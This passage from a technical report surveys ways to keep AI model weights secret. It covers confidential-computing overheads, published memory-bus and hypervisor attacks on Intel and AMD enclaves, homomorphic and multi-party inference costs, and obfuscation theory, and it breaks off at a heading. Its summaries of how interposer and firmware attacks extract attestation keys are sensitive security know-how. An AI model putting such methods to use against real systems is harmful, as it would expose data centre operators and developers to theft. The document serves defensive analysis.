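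In the meantime, a key server can add checks that don't involve the vendor's signature, such as accepting requests only over a private network or requiring a second credential based on a different scheme. A list of approved processors would help less against this attacker, who could compute the private key of any listed processor after seeing its certificate.

### How much slower the model runs

In 2026 measurements, the slowdown from protection ranged from almost nothing to nearly 40%, and most of the difference comes from software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models with protection switched on and off on the same server, which had Intel TDX and eight B200s, the generation of NVIDIA GPUs after the H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*,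 rented a single H100 from Google Cloud. The table's B200 results come from the first study and its H100 results from the second.

| Hardware and software | Model | Load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% |
| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 simultaneous requests | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 32 simultaneous requests | 1.5% |
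| Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 simultaneous requests | 2.8–3.6% |
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, protected speed. The table's percentages are relative to the normal speed, as are Asad and Grunseid's. On the H100, users would also wait 22% longer for the first word from the smaller model and 28% longer from the larger one.

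Protected mode hardly slows the arithmetic. On a single GPU, the main slowdown comes from communication with the CPU, because each command sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. With one common serving program, a model with 9 billion parameters needed about 185 commands for each round of tokens, which adds 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a single bundle removes most of this delay. In the worst case in the table, the GPU also sat idle while the CPU copied each new token back, and the patches let the GPU work during the copying again.

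With several GPUs, protected mode also has to encrypt the traffic between them. The slowdown is greatest when the model gives short answers. With 256-token answers, the eight-GPU loss rose to about 14%. Training, which involves constant traffic between GPUs, lost 10–13%. Protected mode also slows loading. Asad and Grunseid measured copying from main memory to a GPU at 3.5 GB a second, down from 51.6. If 16 GPUs shared the 2 TB model, each would need about 36 seconds to load its 125 GB instead of 2.4, which hardly matters if the model then runs for weeks.

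Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but they publish the high figures too. Their low results are close to earlier ones from ETH Zurich, where Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025) measured losses of 4–8% on H100s. Those losses shrank as batches and inputs grew. They also note that homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, can be up to 10,000 times slower. For a developer willing to tune the software, speed is no longer a good reason to leave this protection off.

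### Attacks on the memory bus

The encryption engine between a server's CPU and its memory is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose one address holds either "yes" or "no". An eavesdropper on the wires who sees ciphertext A, then B, then A again knows that the first value has returned. If they ever learn what A stands for, they can recognize that value each time it appears at that address. The processor leaks these repetitions because of how it uses AES, even though AES itself is unbroken. Public-key encryption avoids this weakness because the confidentiality game requires it to use fresh randomness.

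Vendors accepted this weakness to protect more memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that an earlier version of SGX for personal computers did not encrypt deterministically, and that Intel changed the design to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The newer engines also lack freshness, which means the processor can't tell whether the data it reads is the latest version, because old ciphertext still decrypts correctly.

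Four attacks in 2025 and 2026 exploited one or both of these gaps. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Equipment | Access | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Up to about $1,000, for older DDR4 memory | Physical access to the server | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50, for DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory |
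| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000, for current DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system | An Intel key that certifies attestations, and signing keys from an AMD VM |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts, for DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the host's software | A TDX VM's memory, and a forged measurement |

WireTap and TEE.fail read memory traffic without altering it. In both, the researchers built a dictionary of ciphertexts for data with few possible values. Such a dictionary would be of little use against the weights, since a 16-byte block holds eight two-byte parameters and the same eight rarely recur. It works well against calculations that use a secret key. The attestation key is the most useful one to steal, because its holder can request the data key from the key server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that TEE.fail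 takes three minutes. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for reading memory traffic at about $170,000.

The Battering RAM and DDRop attacks interfere with the memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects memory addresses, which the redesigned DDR5 standard makes impractical. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) instead dropped some writes, so the processor kept using old data. On TDX, they gave their own VM the measurement of a trusted one. They also switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original state, so its attestation looked unchanged afterwards.

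Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption does not cover such attacks, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not issue a CVE, the usual public record of a vulnerability. Its position was the same after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine with a microcode update, its usual way of fixing processors already in use. Some Xeon processors have an optional integrity mode that helps against Battering RAM. This mode would also stop DDRop from reading a victim's memory, but the forged measurement still works.

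The vendors' position is consistent, but their customers have not always known it. RAND's guide to confidential computing repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, explains that TEE designers gave up physical resistance to keep overhead low, so customers must trust the cloud provider to guard the machines.

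### Attacks through software alone

Vendors do promise protection against a malicious hypervisor, but researchers have defeated it too. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) exploits SEV-SNP's deterministic encryption without any extra hardware. The hypervisor is allowed to move a VM's encrypted pages to new addresses, and the researchers recovered passwords and cryptographic keys by watching how the ciphertext changed. A timeline on the site Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights from patterns in ciphertext.

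AMD's newest server processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, which blocks some of these attacks. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior works even with this feature switched on. For the attack, researchers at ETH Zurich left part of the table that records who owns each page of memory unprotected while the processor started up. They could then read and change a protected VM's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious VM's attestation describe a harmless one. The attack needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, but SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls both.

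Skyfall, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, exploits data that the processor leaves in its cache when a VM fails to start. The team recovered a disk-encryption key, the same kind of secret as the model's data key. They altered the test VM to pause at the right moment, but they say a real attacker could succeed without this change.

Unlike the interposer attacks, these flaws have fixes. AMD gives 12 August as the date of its own updates for both, but it planned to give server makers the platform firmware that fixes Skyfall in November and Mior in December. Mior became public in mid-November, so some servers were probably exposed to a published attack for weeks. A key server can refuse to release keys to machines whose reports show old firmware, but the developer then can't use those machines until they are updated.

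### Which attackers it stops

When a model runs in a protected VM, a curious employee of the cloud company who has administrator's rights but doesn't intend to mount an attack sees only ciphertext where the weights would otherwise be readable. According to Jang, the H100 leaves certain control data unencrypted, and the timing of transfers may leak more. This might help someone guess the model's architecture, but it is far from a copy of the weights.

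The protection is worth having against a thief who has taken over the host's software, but it depends on patches. It makes an otherwise easy theft require a flaw in the processor, which is probably enough to stop most criminal groups. But researchers found several such flaws in 2025 and 2026, and an agency that collects unpublished flaws may well have others. A thief can also attack the software inside the VM. TDX protects a complete operating system and everything running on it, and a bug in the program that serves the model could expose the weights even if the chip has no flaw. RAND's requirements for SL4, as Jang summarises them, therefore allow only audited, signed code in the TEE, and that code may output only the model's response.

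A state with access to the building can defeat current hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that an attacker could install an interposer by using a rogue technician, tampering with servers in transit or applying legal compulsion. The equipment is inexpensive. RAND's SL4 requires TEEs to resist physical attack, but RAND noted in 2024 that GPU TEEs did not.

Such an attacker may not need to enter the building. If a key server accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, the attacker can buy one, extract its attestation key in their own laboratory and use that key to forge reports. They would still need a way to contact the key server and a copy of the encrypted file. The developer can prevent this by releasing keys only to listed processors in guarded locations, which Chuang and colleagues recommend and some blockchain projects are already adopting. The attacker then has to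 reach one of the listed machines, so the secrecy of the weights depends on the guards at the data centre and on whether the state can give them orders.

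## Can a model run on weights that stay encrypted?

If the processors in a data centre never decrypted a model's weights, keeping the weights secret would not depend on the centre's guards. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, makes this possible in principle. Secure multi-party computation instead splits the weights among several servers so that no server can read them alone. Researchers have run language models with up to 13 billion parameters using one technique or the other. But this takes thousands of times the resources of ordinary inference, and most of these systems hide the user's question while leaving the weights readable to the server.

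### Adding encrypted numbers

The homomorphic schemes in use today rest on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret from equations with small random errors. A toy version needs only the numbers 0 to 999, with anything larger wrapping round, so that 1,006 counts as 6. Let the secret key be the pair (7, 4). To encrypt a message m between 0 and 9, the key holder picks two random numbers a₁ and a₂ and a small error e, and computes

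b = 7a₁ + 4a₂ + 100m + e (mod 1000).

The ciphertext consists of a₁, a₂ and b. To decrypt it, the key holder subtracts 7a₁ + 4a₂ from b and rounds the result to the nearest hundred, which removes the error.

| Ciphertext | a₁ | a₂ | b | b − 7a₁ − 4a₂ | Message | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of 2 | 312 | 845 | 767 | 203 | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption of 3 | 530 | 217 | 882 | 304 | 3 | 4 |
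| Sum of the two | 842 | 62 | 649 | 507 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 × the first + the second | 466 | 752 | 183 | 913 | 9 | 13 |

Without the key, a server can produce the third row by adding the first two column by column, and the result decrypts to 5. For the fourth row, the server multiplies the encryption of 2 by 3 and adds the encryption of 3. Most of the work in a neural network is likewise multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. Here the weights are 3 and 1, and the server has to know them.

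Adding ciphertexts adds their errors as well as their messages. Once the total error reaches 50, rounding gives the wrong answer. With an error of 4 in each ciphertext, that happens after adding 13 of them. The scheme still needs errors, because without them, anyone who knew the messages in two ciphertexts could usually solve for the key.

### Multiplication and bootstrapping

Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder than adding them. The first two rows contain the noisy values 203 and 304, whose product is 61,712. Dividing by 100 gives about 617, which still rounds to 6. The error is now 17, compared with 7 for the sum. The product also needs a much larger range than 0 to 999.

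The server can't see 203 or 304, so it has to multiply the two formulas, which leaves terms that contain products of the key's numbers, such as 7 × 4. The server removes these terms with an evaluation key, an encrypted copy of those products that the key holder supplies in advance. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference*, a 2026 paper, notes that this extra work often accounts for most of the work in homomorphic computation.

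Dividing by 100 also shrinks the range of numbers available for the next step. Each ciphertext therefore has a level, which is the number of multiplications in a row it can still undergo. At level 0, the server has to refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, a method Craig Gentry introduced in 2009. The key holder gives the server an encryption of the secret key, and the server uses it to carry out the decryption formula homomorphically. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message at a higher level, without revealing the message to the server. Practical schemes assume that it is safe to publish a key encrypted under itself, an assumption nobody has proved from LWE alone.

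Most encrypted language models use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. In CKKS the error counts as ordinary rounding error, so the toy result 507 would mean 5.07. Neural networks tolerate small inaccuracies like this. A CKKS ciphertext has the same form as the toy one but replaces single numbers with polynomials that typically have 65,536 coefficients (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*). One ciphertext can then hold 32,768 values, and a single operation acts on all of them at once. This efficiency comes from a structured lattice.

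### One layer of a transformer

Language models are usually transformers, which pass text through dozens of similar layers. The common test case for encryption is Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues timed one of its middle layers on an H100 GPU, with an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens.

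| Step | What the server computes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Division by a square root, to keep values at a standard size | 0.49 |
| Query, key and value projections | Encrypted values × known weights | 1.09 |
| Attention | Encrypted × encrypted values, and softmax | 1.40 |
| Output projection | Encrypted values × known weights | 0.24 |
| Feed-forward block | Encrypted values × known weights, and an activation function | 4.32 |
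| Bootstrapping | Refreshing of ciphertexts | 2.30 |
| Rearrangement and other work | Moving values between positions in ciphertexts | 1.28 |
| **Total** | | **11.12** |

The products with known weights require many multiplications, but these are the less demanding kind in the fourth row of the toy table. The server can do many of them in parallel, and they use up few levels.

Softmax turns a list of scores into proportions by computing e^x for each score and dividing by the total. CKKS can only add, multiply and move values, so programmers have to replace exponentials, divisions and square roots with polynomials or repeated approximations. A single exponential is fairly easy to approximate. In Fan and colleagues' system, its polynomials have an average degree of about 9 per layer, while those for the inverse square roots in softmax have a total degree of 218. High-degree polynomials need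 many multiplications in a row, and therefore more bootstrapping.

The degree also depends on the range of inputs the polynomial has to cover. A few values in a language model are far larger than the rest, and since every value in the ciphertext goes through the same polynomial, that polynomial has to cover the large ones too. Park and colleagues shrink these outliers by adding special tokens before the prompt and by rotating the model's internal coordinates, which spreads a large value over many positions.

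In the table, the matrix products still take longer than the non-linear steps because the server processes 128 tokens together. When the model writes its answer one token at a time, the non-linear steps can take longer. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that these steps took more than 70% of the time per token in an earlier system. Softmax, for example, needs the reciprocal of a single total, and the ciphertext that holds this total is almost empty but takes as long to process as a full one. On an ordinary processor, computing one reciprocal by repeated approximation took 45.5 seconds. Their system cut this to 4.8 seconds by switching to a different scheme, TFHE, which encrypts one number at a time and can find the reciprocal with a lookup table.

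### Hiding the question or hiding the weights

None of this protects the weights from the server. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the server's weights, and in *Cerium* (2025), Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues assume that the server holds the weights in readable form. An intruder on such a server could copy the model even though every question and answer is encrypted.

A system described as protecting the model may still let the server read the weights. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, surveyed 62 systems and classified 49 as protecting both the user's input and the model. But they define model privacy as hiding the weights from the client, and 43 of the 62 systems involve only a client and a server. The server usually owns the model and can read it.

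Some systems don't hide the weights even from the user. The *Inference* documentation from Zama, a cryptography company, describes a shortcut in which the user's computer decrypts the intermediate values, performs the non-linear steps and sends the results back. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the two sides exchange about 18 MB per token. This arrangement lets the user see the input and output of each weight matrix. With 4,096 independent inputs, the user could work out every entry of a matrix with 4,096 columns by solving linear equations. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a similar arrangement and acknowledges that a determined user could extract the weights.

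To hide the weights from the machine that runs the model, the developer has to encrypt them as well. Leaving the question unencrypted would then save little computation. After the first multiplication by an encrypted weight, all the intermediate values are encrypted too, so nearly every later product multiplies two ciphertexts.

Encrypted weights would also take more space. With ROSETTA's settings, a ciphertext that allows one more multiplication takes about 1.5 MB, or 47 bytes for each value it holds, so the 2 TB model would grow to at least 47 TB. Servers often store extra copies of the weights in a form that speeds up the products. For Llama-3-8B, these copies took 112 TB before Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to 982 GB. Their compression relies on repetition in the unencrypted data, so it would probably not work on ciphertexts, which look random.

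Researchers have encrypted the weights of smaller networks. *Volley Revolver* (2025), for example, describes a way to classify images without revealing the image or the model's parameters. But the homomorphic systems that have run Llama models, including all those compared below, leave the weights unencrypted.

Someone also has to decrypt the answer. *FHEON* (2025) describes a setup in which a user sends an encrypted question to an encrypted model in the cloud and decrypts the result with their own private key. In ordinary homomorphic encryption, the question and the weights must use the same key, so a user who obtained a copy of the encrypted weights could decrypt them. A developer who sells access would instead keep the key on its own machine, away from the data centre, and decrypt each answer there for the user. A thief would then need both the key and the encrypted weights.

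This machine must not release exact CKKS results. In the toy example, anyone who sees the ciphertext (842, 62, 649) and the exact result 507 knows that 842 times the first number in the key plus 62 times the second equals 142. That equation contains no error, and enough equations like it reveal the key. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio published this attack in 2020. The key holder can prevent it by adding fresh random noise to each result before releasing it.

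### Splitting the weights among servers

In secure multi-party computation (MPC), the developer gives each server a random-looking share of every weight. With two servers and numbers from 0 to 999, a weight of 6 might become 731 and 275, which add up to 1,006, or 6 when only the last three digits are kept. Either share alone is consistent with every possible weight. Shamir's scheme provides the same kind of secrecy, but in MPC the servers compute with their shares and never put the secret back together.

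Each server can add its own shares without contacting the other. To multiply, the servers need a Beaver triple, which consists of shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. Suppose the weight is w = 6 and the input is x = 7.

| Number | Server A's share | Server B's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 731 | 275 | 6 |
| Input x | 402 | 605 | 7 |
| Random a | 400 | 621 | 21 |
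| Random b | 318 | 735 | 53 |
| c = ab | 907 | 206 | 113 |
| Product wx | 427 | 615 | 42 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x.
2. The servers exchange these results and add them up. Both now know that w − a = −15 and x − b = −46. Because a and b are random, this tells them nothing about w or x.
3. They use the identity wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b). Each server puts in its own shares of a, b and c, and only server A adds the last term, which is 690.

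The servers now hold 427 and 615, which add up to 1,042, or 42 modulo 1,000. They can use the same method on whole matrices. Since the weights don't change, the servers need to exchange the masked weights only once. After that, they exchange only masked inputs for the matrix products.

Non-linear steps need many more exchanges, because the servers have to compare and exponentiate numbers they cannot see. According to Das and colleagues, these steps account for most of the communication and running time. Some systems reduce the exchanges by preparing more material in advance. SIGMA (2024) needs between 255 and 419 GB of precomputed keys for each query to a model with 7 to 13 billion parameters. *FuseFSS* (2026) replaces SIGMA's hand-written protocols for non-linear steps with automatically generated ones but still relies on precomputed keys.

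The weights stay secret only if the servers don't pool their shares. A dealer who prepares the triples could also learn the weights with help from one server. In the example, the dealer knows that a = 21, so if either server reveals that w − a = −15, the dealer can work out that w = 6. The developer could act as the dealer, since it already knows the weights, but it would then have to produce new triples for every query.

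Two servers in one company's data centres, with the same administrators and software flaws, would give little protection. Das and colleagues also found that 55 of the 62 systems assume that every party follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it sees, but an intruder who has taken over a server might not follow the protocol.

### Measured costs

The homomorphic systems in the next table all hide the user's question but leave the weights readable to the server. Some times are for reading an encrypted 128-token prompt, and others are for writing one token of the answer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so an increase means lower quality. The table also includes *TurboFHE* (2026), by You, Yang and colleagues, and *Cachemir* (2026), by Yu, Soto and colleagues.

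| System | Model | Hardware | Task | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | Read 128 tokens | 366 s | Perplexity +0.9%, simulated without encryption |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight B200s | Read 128 tokens | 43 s | Checked with multiple-choice questions |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | Read 128 tokens | 21.6 s | Numerical error of 0.035% |
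| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | Write one token | 33 s | No loss of perplexity in a simulation |
| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | Write one token | Under 100 s | Perplexity +1.4%, simulated for *ROSETTA* |
| *ROSETTA* | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | Write one token | 5.2–6.8 min | Perplexity +1.6%, simulated |

These rows are not a ranking, because published results are rarely directly comparable. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of systems in their survey and found only one pair whose results were. ROSETTA reports that Cachemir, rebuilt in ROSETTA's own software, took 8 to 10 minutes per token, several times the published figure. The systems also differ in how much of the input they encrypt, and Park and colleagues encrypt only the last 128 of 4,096 tokens. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20 CKKS systems, found that only 20%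 run an unmodified model while encrypting the whole prompt.

Communication is a smaller problem here than in MPC. The user sends reusable evaluation keys, which typically total 10 to 50 GB, and after that the parties exchange only encrypted questions and answers.

These systems are improving quickly. On eight H100s, an early version of Cerium took 295 seconds to process 128 input tokens, and its published version takes 62. TurboFHE takes 25.3 seconds with a different method for running the model. Most of the improvement comes from better software, so progress may slow as programmers run out of inefficiencies to fix.

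Encrypted inference is still far slower than ordinary inference. Jayashankar and colleagues report that a single B200 GPU processes the same prompt without encryption in 0.02 seconds. Their encrypted version takes 43 seconds on eight B200s, or about 17,000 times as much GPU time. Al Badawi and colleagues also put the difference in running time at roughly four orders of magnitude.

A model with a trillion parameters would be 125 times as large as Llama-3-8B. If the time per token grew in proportion, ROSETTA's 5.2 minutes would become about 11 hours. Its measured times grow more slowly, from 2.7 minutes at 1.1 billion parameters to 5.2 minutes at 8 billion, and extending that curve to a trillion gives about 25 minutes. The time is probably closer to 11 hours, because matrix products make up more of the work in larger models. At these speeds, a 500-token answer would take between nine days and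 seven months on one A100, even if the model fitted in its memory. Running the model with its weights encrypted as well would take longer still.

Many large models save computation by using only a few of their parts, called experts, for each token. A server that saw which experts a question activated would learn something about the question, so a private system has to hide the choice. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient way to do this in two-party computation. With this method, a model 63 times larger takes 15 times as long to run.

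The largest model fully protected by MPC in Das and colleagues' survey has 13 billion parameters, and that maximum has not risen since 2024. They therefore projected costs for larger models, starting from published measurements of the older systems in this table, SIGMA and *PUMA* (2023).

| System | Who could read the weights | Per token, 7–13 billion parameters | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
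|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024), two parties and a dealer | Neither party alone, if the developer splits the weights between them | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB | 115 s, 58 GB | 6.4 min, 188 GB |
| PUMA (2023), three servers | No server alone | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 hours, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee (2025), client and server | The server | 14 min, 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours, 18 GB | 13 hours, 43 GB |

SIGMA's times leave out the precomputed keys. At 70 billion parameters, the keys would total 1.4 TB per query and take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. If the same trends continued to a trillion parameters, each token would take about 12 minutes and use 9 TB of keys. A 500-token answer would take four days and nearly 5,000 TB of keys. That might be tolerable for a few very valuable queries, but not for a public service.

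### What a later break would expose

A data centre that runs a model on homomorphically encrypted weights has to store those weights, so anyone with access to its disks can keep a copy. If someone later solves the underlying lattice problem, that copy can be decrypted. A developer who only needs to store the weights can encrypt them with AES-256 and keep the key offline, but a server can't compute efficiently on AES ciphertexts, so it has to hold the weights under lattice-based encryption.

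The evaluation keys are exposed to the same attack. They contain encryptions made from the secret key, so an attacker who breaks one may not need to attack the weights directly. CKKS also uses structured lattices, which new attacks targeted in 2026. Many implementations save levels by making the secret key sparse, meaning that it is mostly zeros. In ROSETTA, only 192 of the key's 65,536 numbers are nonzero, and Cerium uses a temporary key with only 32 nonzero numbers. Their designers chose settings that give 128 bits of security against the attacks they considered, but sparsity gives attackers one more feature to exploit.

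If the developer encrypts only the questions, someone who breaks the encryption can read old questions and answers but not the weights, which were never in the recorded ciphertexts.

With secret shares, someone who copies one server's share in 2026 still can't work out the weights from it in 2046, however much mathematics advances. But the developer has to deliver the shares safely, for example on disks carried by hand. If both shares were sent over an ordinary encrypted connection, an eavesdropper could record them, decrypt them later and add them together to recover the weights.

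The computation can also reintroduce hardness assumptions. Two servers that make triples without a dealer usually exchange homomorphic ciphertexts or use other public-key methods. Each server can record those messages and may be able to work out the other's shares if the underlying assumption fails. SIGMA uses a dealer, but its precomputed keys rely on a pseudorandom generator, commonly built from AES. Three servers can avoid computational assumptions if they have private connections and no two of them collude, but practical systems often save communication by generating some of their randomness from short keys, which again requires a computational assumption.

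The servers also have to stay independent for as long as the weights need to stay secret, and they could lose that independence if, for example, one company bought another. Proactive secret sharing, which periodically refreshes the shares, would protect against a thief who copies them from different servers years apart, but it is much more work for weights than for a key. With the 64-bit arithmetic common in MPC, a trillion-parameter model needs at least 8 TB of shares on each server, and each refresh has to replace all of them and erase the old backups.

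## Can a model be handed to a user without revealing its weights?

With homomorphic encryption, someone with the key must decrypt every answer. A developer who wanted customers to run a model on their own computers without connecting to the developer would need program obfuscation instead. An obfuscator turns a program into another program that gives the same outputs but reveals nothing more about how it works. The user would type an unencrypted question and read an unencrypted answer, but couldn't extract the weights.

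Software companies have scrambled their code for decades to discourage tampering. *Obfuscation* (Buterin, 2026) compares these methods to the Caesar cipher because people regularly break them. Cryptographers looking for a method with a security proof have found that the ideal version is impossible and that a weaker version is possible but far too slow to use.

### Why no obfuscator works for every program

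Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a virtual black box. Anything an attacker could work out from its code, they could also work out by sending inputs to a sealed copy and reading the outputs. In symbols, for every efficient attacker A who studies the obfuscated program O(C) and answers yes or no, there must be an efficient simulator S that can only query C, such that

| Pr[A says yes, given O(C)] − Pr[S says yes, given queries to C] |

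is negligible. Handing over such a model would reveal no more than letting the user put unlimited questions to it on the developer's server.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. The proof uses two programs that share a pair of random strings, α and β, each of, say, 128 bits:

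- **The vault** outputs β if its input is α, and zeros for any other input.
- **The tester** takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

An attacker with the code of both programs, however scrambled, can feed the vault's code to the tester and get 1. A dummy that always outputs zeros would give 0 instead. An attacker who can only send inputs can't run this test, because they don't have the vault's code. They can't tell the vault from the dummy by its outputs either, because they would see only zeros unless they guessed α, and a billion billion guesses would succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10^-21. The code therefore always reveals something that the black box hides.

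Barak and colleagues combine the vault and the tester into a single program by adding a switch that selects between them. A circuit accepts inputs of a fixed length, and the obfuscated vault may be too long for the tester, so they redesign the tester to let an attacker process the vault gate by gate. This version needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that these exist. But if an efficient obfuscator existed, one-way functions would too, so the impossibility of efficient obfuscators doesn't depend on any hardness assumption.

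The proof shows that every general method fails on some programs, but the programs it uses are contrived. The vault alone is easy to protect. The developer can store a hash of α, along with β encrypted under a key derived from α, much as a website stores hashes of passwords. Other functions need no protection. A user can recover every weight of a purely linear model by asking it enough questions, for example, so publishing the weights reveals nothing that a black box would have kept secret.

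Nobody has shown where a large language model falls between these cases. Limiting obfuscation to simple programs would not avoid the problem. Barak and colleagues showed that even some shallow circuits of threshold gates cannot be obfuscated, assuming, for example, that factoring is hard. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much like a simple artificial neuron.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

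Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient attacker can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

Many sets of weights compute the same function. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, a developer can double all the weights leading into a neuron and halve those leading out without changing the network's output. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change it either. An attacker who sees an obfuscated network can't tell which of these versions the developer started with. This is a weak guarantee, because any version would be as useful to the attacker as the original.

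Yet iO hides as much as any other obfuscator could. Suppose some method, Best, does hide a model's weights. The developer pads the model C with useless instructions until it is as long as Best(C), then applies iO. The padded model and Best(C) have the same size and outputs, so iO(padded C) looks just like iO(Best(C)). Anyone with Best(C) could compute iO(Best(C)), so it reveals nothing that Best(C) hides. The developer therefore gets the protection of Best without knowing how Best works.

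This argument doesn't show that a method like Best exists for a given model. An obfuscator with unlimited time could replace each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that computes the same function. Equivalent networks would become identical, so the obfuscator would satisfy the definition perfectly, but its output might expose a usable set of weights.

If iO did hide the weights, a customer could run the model but would find it much harder to fine-tune it or remove its safeguards. The customer could still copy the whole program because, as Buterin notes, obfuscation can't prevent copying. A built-in limit of 1,000 questions would therefore fail, since the customer could restart from a fresh copy.

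An efficient iO would also defeat some watermarks. A developer might rearrange each customer's weights slightly, without changing the outputs, to trace leaks, but a customer could make this mark undetectable by obfuscating their copy. Barak and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead change the program's output on a random input and use obfuscation to hide the change.

### Four assumptions, one of them weak against quantum computers

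For almost two decades, every proposed iO scheme relied on assumptions its inventors had made up for it, and other cryptographers broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction from four assumptions that researchers had already studied for other reasons.

| Assumption | What an attacker should be unable to do | Does Shor's algorithm break it? |
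|---|---|---|
| SXDH | Given gˣ and gʸ, tell gˣʸ from a random element, in either of two groups linked by a bilinear map | Yes |
| LWE | Tell equations with small random errors from random numbers | No |
| LPN over large fields | The same, where most equations have no error and a few have large ones | No |
| Local pseudorandom generator | Tell its output from random bits, although each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed | No |

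The bilinear map can multiply two hidden numbers, but only once, so it can evaluate hidden formulas of degree 2. Pseudorandom generators usually need a higher degree. Jain and colleagues solved this by publishing the generator's seed under an LPN mask. Because few of the mask's errors are nonzero, most of the computation can use the public, masked seed, and a short secret correction of degree 2 fixes the rest.

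The construction needs all four assumptions in a strong form that also rules out certain attacks slower than polynomial time. Later versions need only three, according to *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025), but they still use bilinear maps. A large quantum computer would therefore break the protection on every copy of an obfuscated model that customers had kept.

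Lattices are the obvious alternative, but an obfuscated program has to reveal its final output, and ordinary LWE encryption has no safe way to do this without the key. Lattice-based schemes therefore publish hints that decrypt only the output, and their security relies on the assumption that the hints expose nothing else. Hsieh and colleagues list attacks or counterexamples for all the earlier assumptions of this kind that they examined. Their own replacement uses hints that look random when taken alone, which blocks the known attacks, but it is too new to have been tested for long. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, propose another candidate. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (December 2025) still described all the lattice-based candidates as relying on non-standard assumptions, many of which have been broken. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability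 Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) likewise reports that no post-quantum scheme based on well-founded assumptions is known.

### How slow it is

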